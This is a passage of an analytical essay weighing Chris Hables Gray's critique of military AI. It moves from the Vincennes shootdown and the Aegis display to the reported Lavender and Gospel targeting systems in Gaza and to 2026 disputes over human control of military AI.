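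James Nugent's reply, published with Gray's piece by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, is strongest on the weapons. A warship tries to stop an attacker as far away as possible. The *Vincennes* would use its missiles first, then its five-inch guns, then electronic deception and decoys, with the Phalanx, which reaches about a mile, as a last resort. Rogers would have turned to missiles even if every gun had been working. Nugent notes that Gray's own Aegis paper says the loss of the gun did not contribute to the disaster. Aegis was also never in automatic mode, and people made the decision to fire.

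This rules out the Phalanx theory, including the faked tests. The jammed gun mattered because it took up the captain's attention and led to the violent turn, not for the reason Gray suggests. Nugent also dismisses the argument that the missiles needed distance, saying that no captain would let a threat come that close. But Crowe's review describes Rogers as fast approaching "a point of no return with his Standard missiles", so a constraint like the one Gray describes did help set the deadline.

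Gray's account of the strategy is weaker. Cox writes that the captain of the *Vincennes* broke his orders and that his superior did not know the ship was in Iranian waters, so it doesn't appear to have been sent there as a provocation. But Cox supports Gray's suspicion that people trusted the better computer too much. The captain of the *Sides* saw the aircraft climbing steadily without a fighter's radar emissions and concluded it was an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed Aegis was giving the *Vincennes* a better picture.

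Nugent's best-known point is that Aegis did not decide to fire. This does not refute Gray's claim that the system failed, because the system includes the people who pressed the buttons. Nugent also concedes most of what Gray's claim requires. He agrees that the display was at fault and that the crew had never trained for an encounter with an airliner, and he thinks such training would probably have exposed the problem with the display.

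The main weakness of Gray's list is its length. A navy can learn from it that its display, training, doctrine and foreign policy all contributed, but not which to change first.

### Ding's explanation

Ding offers a narrower explanation based on how the Pentagon buys software. RCA won the main Aegis contract in 1969 and developed the system by the "waterfall" method, in which engineers fix the requirements at the start and users see the product only near the end. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier systems in the Vietnam War, asked for an indicator to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but his managers refused. Without the indicator, operators had to compare readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic themselves during battle. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few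 hours.

Jaffe spoke to Ding more than thirty years after the event, and his managers had reasons, including limited screen space and the danger of overloading operators. Ding's other evidence is harder to discount. Before the shootdown, Congress's auditors had interviewed people about Aegis testing, and they published their report three weeks after it. They found that crews in sea trials could work out roughly when and where the mock attacks would come. Crowe, who defended Rogers, also recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, which could not display altitude in real time.

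It is less clear whether the indicator would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry before Crowe did, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The air-warfare officer also had the altitude on his console the whole time and did not check it.

Ding's explanation is more useful than Gray's to someone designing the next system. The researcher Nancy Leveson, whom the blogger egdaylight quotes, makes a similar point more generally: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". But a better display would not have kept the *Vincennes* out of Iranian waters or out of a gun battle beneath an air route, so Gray's wider list is still needed.

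### Whether a person in the loop helps

Gray uses the word "cyborg" for the joining of soldier and machine. Gray regards more and more systems as combinations of "the evolved and the made", and sees soldiers as increasingly built into their weapons. This helps explain why it makes little sense to ask whether the man or the machine shot down the airliner in the *Vincennes* case. The men in the ship's control room saw only symbols and numbers, and one of them attached the label "F-14" to a symbol on the large screen. The missiles could not launch until an operator pressed a button marked "FIRING AUTHORIZE".

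The idea can obscure individual responsibility within the system. The Pentagon punished nobody for the shootdown. It even withdrew a mild letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false reports, and Rogers later received a medal. An account of the whole system should identify who could have prevented the failure, and Gray's list does not always do this.

The strongest case for more automation begins with speed. Crowe justified sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf by citing the threat of Iran's Silkworm missile, whose flight time he put at "a matter of seconds". A crew that has to discuss how to respond to such a missile may be killed before it decides. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, as summarised by NDU Press (2020), also argues that machines are free of self-preservation, anger and revenge, and so should break the laws of war less often than people do. The *Vincennes* case seems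 to support him. Crist's review attributes the false reports partly to fatigue and stress, while the machine, which is subject to neither, recorded the altitude correctly.

Aegis could record an aircraft's altitude, but Crowe stressed that it could not identify the type of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgment. The airliner's first label was "unknown, assumed enemy", and Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way on that label alone, with no mention of an F-14. An automatic system's freedom from fear helps only if its firing rule is right. A system with a rule to fire on any aircraft with that label that kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have launched.

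Automation is easiest to justify against a target like an incoming missile at sea, which leaves almost no time to respond and which few harmless objects resemble. It is much harder to justify over a busy air route. Ding describes how Patriot batteries, whose makers had added automatic engagement software, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A known fault in telling friend from foe was central to these incidents.

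Removing people also removes the kind of judgment that mattered in 1960, when someone considered that Khrushchev was in New York, a fact that came from neither the radar nor its computer. The captain of the *Sides* had such judgment too, but it did no good because he deferred to a better machine. Rogers had less than four minutes between the first warning and the decision, during a gun battle, and he relied on what his crew told him about the screens. Smith thought giving a person a few seconds to make such a decision was as alarming as giving the decision to a computer, and suggested using treaties to slow weapons down.

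A human in the loop is thus not a sufficient safeguard. The *Vincennes* met that formal requirement because a man pressed the button. The person also needs time, some information from a source other than the screen, and a real chance to refuse.

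## AI targeting in Gaza as a test of the critique

After Hamas and other groups killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) bombed Gaza with the help of software that recommended buildings and people to strike. These were decision-support systems, so the formal decision stayed with a person, as it had on the *Vincennes*. Unlike the showcase projects of Strategic Computing, they worked well enough for an army to use them in a long war. Gaza therefore tests, as DARPA's failures could not, whether a military wins once it has the AI it wants.

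### Gray's account of the war

Gray gave an early answer in "Military AI, sacred violence and war in the Middle East", an article for the Spanish journal *Teknokultura* that Gray (2024) summarises in *Gaza and AI*. Gray describes Israeli policy as collective punishment, disproportionate response, assassination and ethnic cleansing. Its distant origins, in Gray's account, are the land seizures of the colonial powers, and its recent causes are a turn in Israeli politics towards Biblical fundamentalism and "an irrational enthusiasm for new military technologies". Gray argues that the two recent causes together degraded the IDF's code of ethics. In a post on the American political site Daily Kos, Gray gives Gospel, the system that recommends buildings as targets, as the example of this enthusiasm.

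*AI, Sacred Violence, and War* extends the argument to more systems, including Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, and Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets aimed at Israel. Gray discusses Gospel together with Lavender, which recommends people as targets, and Where's Daddy, which detects when a person is in a particular place. Gray claims that Israel perfected such systems on Palestinians and uses this to market them. Gray also accuses Israel of war crimes, crimes against humanity and a strategy "approaching genocide". Israel rejects the charge of genocide and says it is defending itself against Hamas.

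In the book, AI stands for "algorithmic intelligence". The term suits Gray's argument because an algorithm is a procedure that somebody wrote for a purpose. "Artificial intelligence" makes it easier to imagine a machine with its own judgment, and an army could then blame that machine.

The religious half of the thesis explains Israel's war aims better than it explains its targeting software. Downey (2025) notes in *The alibi of AI* that the IDF was using such systems in Gaza by 2021. That was before the December 2022 coalition gave religious far-right parties the finance and national security ministries. The IDF also had secular reasons to want many targets quickly, having just failed to stop the deadliest attack in Israel's history.

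### From surveillance to a strike

The process begins with years of surveillance. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Algorithmic Supply Chains* lists drones, cameras, checkpoints, mobile phones and digital platforms among the sources, and The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) adds tools that recognise people by face or gait. A 2025 yearbook article from IEMed, a Barcelona research institute, describes a language model that the intelligence unit 8200 reportedly trained on Palestinians' Arabic conversations. Analysts can ask it about particular people.

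Most of what is publicly known about the next stage concerns a program called Lavender, and comes from six Israeli intelligence sources who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to them, engineers gave the program data on people they already believed to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program found features these people shared, such as changing phones often or being in a chat group with a known militant, and looked for the same features in most of Gaza's population. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Officers then chose a cut-off, and everyone who scored above it became a possible target.

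The cut-off matters as much as the program, since lowering it adds people to the list who look less and less like known militants. The training examples matter too. One source complained that the engineers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when choosing them and included civil defence workers, which would make the program more likely to pick out other civil defence workers.

This was the first point at which a person reviewed an individual name. Once an officer accepted the name, Where's Daddy followed the target and sent an alert when he reached his family's home. The planners estimated how many bystanders a strike would kill, a figure the army calls NAZA, from the Hebrew for collateral damage. They chose a weapon, and a commander approved or refused the strike.

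Software can also help to protect civilians at the planning stage. The cyber-intelligence specialist Matías Rott gives an example in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*. A bomb that hits one side of a building may damage the house next door, while one from the other direction may direct its blast over open ground. A computer can compare these options faster than a planner with a map.

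The referees of Gray's article wanted more of this kind of detail, though all three praised the article. *Teknokultura* published their comments as *Open Peer Review of article Vol.21 N.2*. Reviewer A asked Gray to be more specific about how the army's data types and collection methods are linked to what the AI decides. Without this, a reader cannot tell whether a wrongful death came from bad data, a low cut-off or a careless approval. Reviewer B suggested adding the technology and war rhetoric of Hamas, perhaps in a later article. This would probably have helped Gray's argument, because on 7 October Hamas used cheap drones to drop explosives on the cameras and remote-controlled guns of one of the most automated borders in the world.

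### The figures and the army's reply

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told an interviewer before the war that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machine produced 100 a day. Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people and was wrong about roughly one in ten. One of them, an officer, recalled spending 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure that the target was a man.

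The error rate is uncertain. It came from a manual check of a few hundred names about two weeks into the war, after which the army approved the list for general use. The checkers compared names with the army's own idea of who belonged to Hamas, so they could have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. If the rate held for the whole list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The figure of 20 seconds per name is one officer's recollection, but it would explain how people kept up with the machine. At that pace, five officers could have reviewed all 37,000 names in a working week.

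More witnesses have come forward since. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel testify in *NAZA*, a documentary that won a prize at the Venice festival. However, Abraham co-directed the film, which draws on his earlier reporting, so it adds testimony but no independent investigator.

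The IDF answered the film in a statement on 1 October 2026. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reproduces the statement, in which the IDF says that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike". According to the IDF, authorised intelligence officers identify the targets, other professionals plan the strikes, and operational commanders decide. It describes Lavender as a database that assists analysts, and says that being listed in it does not by itself make someone an approved target. The IDF adds that most of the interviewees saw only the early intelligence stages, and that it has reviewed hundreds of incidents as a result of its own post-strike assessments. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, the army blames Hamas for using civilians as shields, and the newspaper reports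 that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. The IDF also concedes that its people make more mistakes when they have little time, as in the rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024.

These accounts contradict each other less than the argument over the film suggests, because an officer can approve every target and still spend 20 seconds on each. The sharpest dispute is over how many civilians the army was willing to kill. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The IDF denies that its directives ever automatically authorised a fixed number. But The Jerusalem Post has reported that when the army does set a figure for acceptable civilian deaths, it intends this as a minimum condition, and a strike still needs approval. Abraham's own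 report says that a strike on someone Lavender had marked remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

Both sides therefore accept that people approved the strikes and that someone estimated the civilian deaths beforehand. They disagree about how much thought went into those decisions. Records of how long officers took to review strikes and how often they refused them would settle much of this disagreement, but the IDF has not published them.

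### Do more targets bring victory?

Gray argues that AI does not win such wars because, although it raises the number of targets, destroying more targets does not bring political victory.

The first step is mostly right, though AI cannot account for the whole increase. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) notes that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. At Kochavi's rate of 100 a day, the machine would have produced only 3,500 targets in those 35 days. The rest must have come from a faster machine, targets the army had stored up, other methods or looser standards.

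The army was under pressure to hit more targets. According to an Israeli newspaper account that Ben Daniel cites, Herzi Halevi, then head of the armed forces, told ministers two days into the war that Israeli aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi said the army did not have that many approved targets, and Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets. Bring down buildings."

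Ben Daniel's conclusion that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI is doubtful, because air forces destroyed cities long before they had computers to choose the targets. American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night in 1945. Ben Daniel argues more convincingly that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate decisions, each of which a lawyer could defend. Such software is useful to an army that wants both a very large bombing campaign and a file on every target.

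The evidence for the second step is fairly good. Israel killed most of Hamas's senior leaders and destroyed much of its arsenal. By July 2025 UN satellite analysis showed damage to about 78 percent of the buildings in Gaza, and by February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. Yet when a ceasefire began in October 2025, Hamas still controlled the areas that Israeli troops had left, and most of the hostages who came home alive did so through negotiated deals. A supporter of the war could answer that its main purpose was to make another 7 October impossible, and by that standard Israel gained something. But for Gray, war today is about "winning hearts and minds, not body counts", and by that standard it is hard to see any gain.

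The conclusion is too broad. It holds for AI that produces targets but not for Iron Dome, which has stopped a great many rockets from hitting Israeli towns regardless of what people in Gaza think of Israel. It would also apply equally to a target list that clerks had drawn up by hand. If Gray is right, the failure in Gaza lay in the strategy of winning by destroying more targets, which the software carried out efficiently.

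This claim is better than Gray's 1998 remark that the military had applied AI to battle "with no success", which progress in AI could refute at any time. A more productive Gospel would not refute this claim, because it would only generate more targets, and generating targets was not bringing victory.

### The software and the rules

Several critics of the war think the attention to algorithms is misplaced. In *Ghost in a rhetorical machine*, Fang objects to treating AI systems as something outside our humanity. Jacobin's *Israel’s War Crimes in Gaza Show the Real Danger of AI* (2024) calls AI a tool for atrocities that are "100% man-made".

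A rough calculation shows why better identification would not answer the main objection. Suppose the army strikes 100 supposed junior operatives at home under a limit of 15 civilian deaths each, the lower of the figures Abraham's sources gave. If Lavender is wrong about ten of the men, the limit permits 150 bystander deaths around those ten and 1,350 around the other 90. A perfect Lavender would therefore remove only a tenth of the bystander deaths the limit allows. These figures are ceilings, not estimates of how many people died, and the IDF denies that such a limit gave automatic approval. People also made the decisions to strike junior men in their homes and to use unguided bombs on many of them.

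The software still caused some harm of its own. According to Abraham's sources, one program estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house of ten counted as five, even if all ten were inside. An officer trying to stay within the limit could therefore exceed it without knowing. This is an example of the gap Brian Smith described between the model and the world. Where's Daddy had a similar weakness, since hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, and sometimes the family was home without the target.

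The rules and the software also made each other more harmful. The sources said that in earlier wars the army marked people to be killed at home only if they were senior, and investigated each of them at length. With Lavender it could mark tens of thousands of junior men, so a permissive rule that would once have applied to a few houses now applied to very many.

The same arithmetic explains how precision can raise the number of dead. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths per strike but the air force strikes three times as often, total civilian deaths rise by half. Ben Daniel says something like this happened in Israel even before the war, as the accuracy of bombs became an argument for using more force. Lucy Suchman was one of the scientists who criticised the Strategic Computing plan in 1984. In 4S's *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, Suchman goes further than Ben Daniel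 and calls the promise of AI-enabled precision a "confabulation". Suchman cites the death toll and the ruined buildings as evidence, but both would look much the same if the bombs had hit exactly what their users chose.

### Support or alibi

Anthony King, the sociologist who found "AI fetishism" among military insiders, argues in a 2025 book that military AI supports decisions and does not replace people. This fits the IDF's account. It also fits most of what the army's accusers describe, since people chose the training examples, set the cut-off and gave the orders. King's view therefore doesn't excuse the army, and implies that the people in charge are, if anything, more responsible. Its weakness is that "support" covers both an analyst who studies a file for a day and one who glances at it for 20 seconds.

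Downey cares most about that difference. He calls the human in the loop a "convenient fallacy" and blames automation bias, the tendency of people under pressure to defer to a machine's answer. He argues that AI gives an army an alibi, because the calculation makes the killing look objective and an officer's approval makes it look supervised. He weakens this case by also writing as if AI generated threats on its own, since an alibi implies that people were responsible. His argument about threshold values is stronger, because people can adjust these cut-offs until the machine identifies as many enemies as they want.

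In a footnote, Downey cites the opposite view of Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who argue that reliance on AI makes people more important because somebody has to decide what the machine should maximise. Lindsay also doubts that war provides the conditions AI needs to work well. Gaza supports their argument about people, though not in a reassuring way, and suggests that some responsibility lies with the commanders who set the cut-off and the limits. According to research described in Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones*, blame tends to pass instead to the technology or its end users.

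Gray's idea of technophilia implies that the officers believed in the machine, while Downey's idea of an alibi requires only that they could use it as an excuse. One of Abraham's sources seems to have done both to some degree. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, and said of Lavender, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

### Practice in 2026

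AI also played a part in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in early 2026. *The AI Struggle for Middle Earth in the U.S.-Israel War on Iran* (Athanasiadis, 2026) describes the role of defence companies with names from Tolkien. The best known is Palantir, whose Maven software appears in Gray's book. On the third day of the attack on Tehran, Iranian rockets hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This supports Gray's 1998 warning that the societies most dependent on information are the easiest to disrupt.

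The war is weaker evidence for Gray's view of victory. According to the Spanish commentary from ACAMI (2026), it was still too early in May 2026 to know whether talks in Pakistan would lead Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and give up its nuclear programme. The bombing had not settled either question by then, but that does not mean the war was lost.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, partly supports Gray's critique. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, a month after a court in California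 found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation. Gray would expect a military to want intelligent machines without an outsider's limits on their use. But his picture of a military-industrial complex that profits from perpetual war does not easily account for a supplier that risks government business over such limits. The dispute also does not show that the Pentagon plans to remove people from decisions to kill.

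In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains this. If the agreement holds, it is slight evidence against Gray's expectation that rival powers will keep racing for AI weapons. But it would restrain them only if "involved" were defined more precisely, because the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was also involved.
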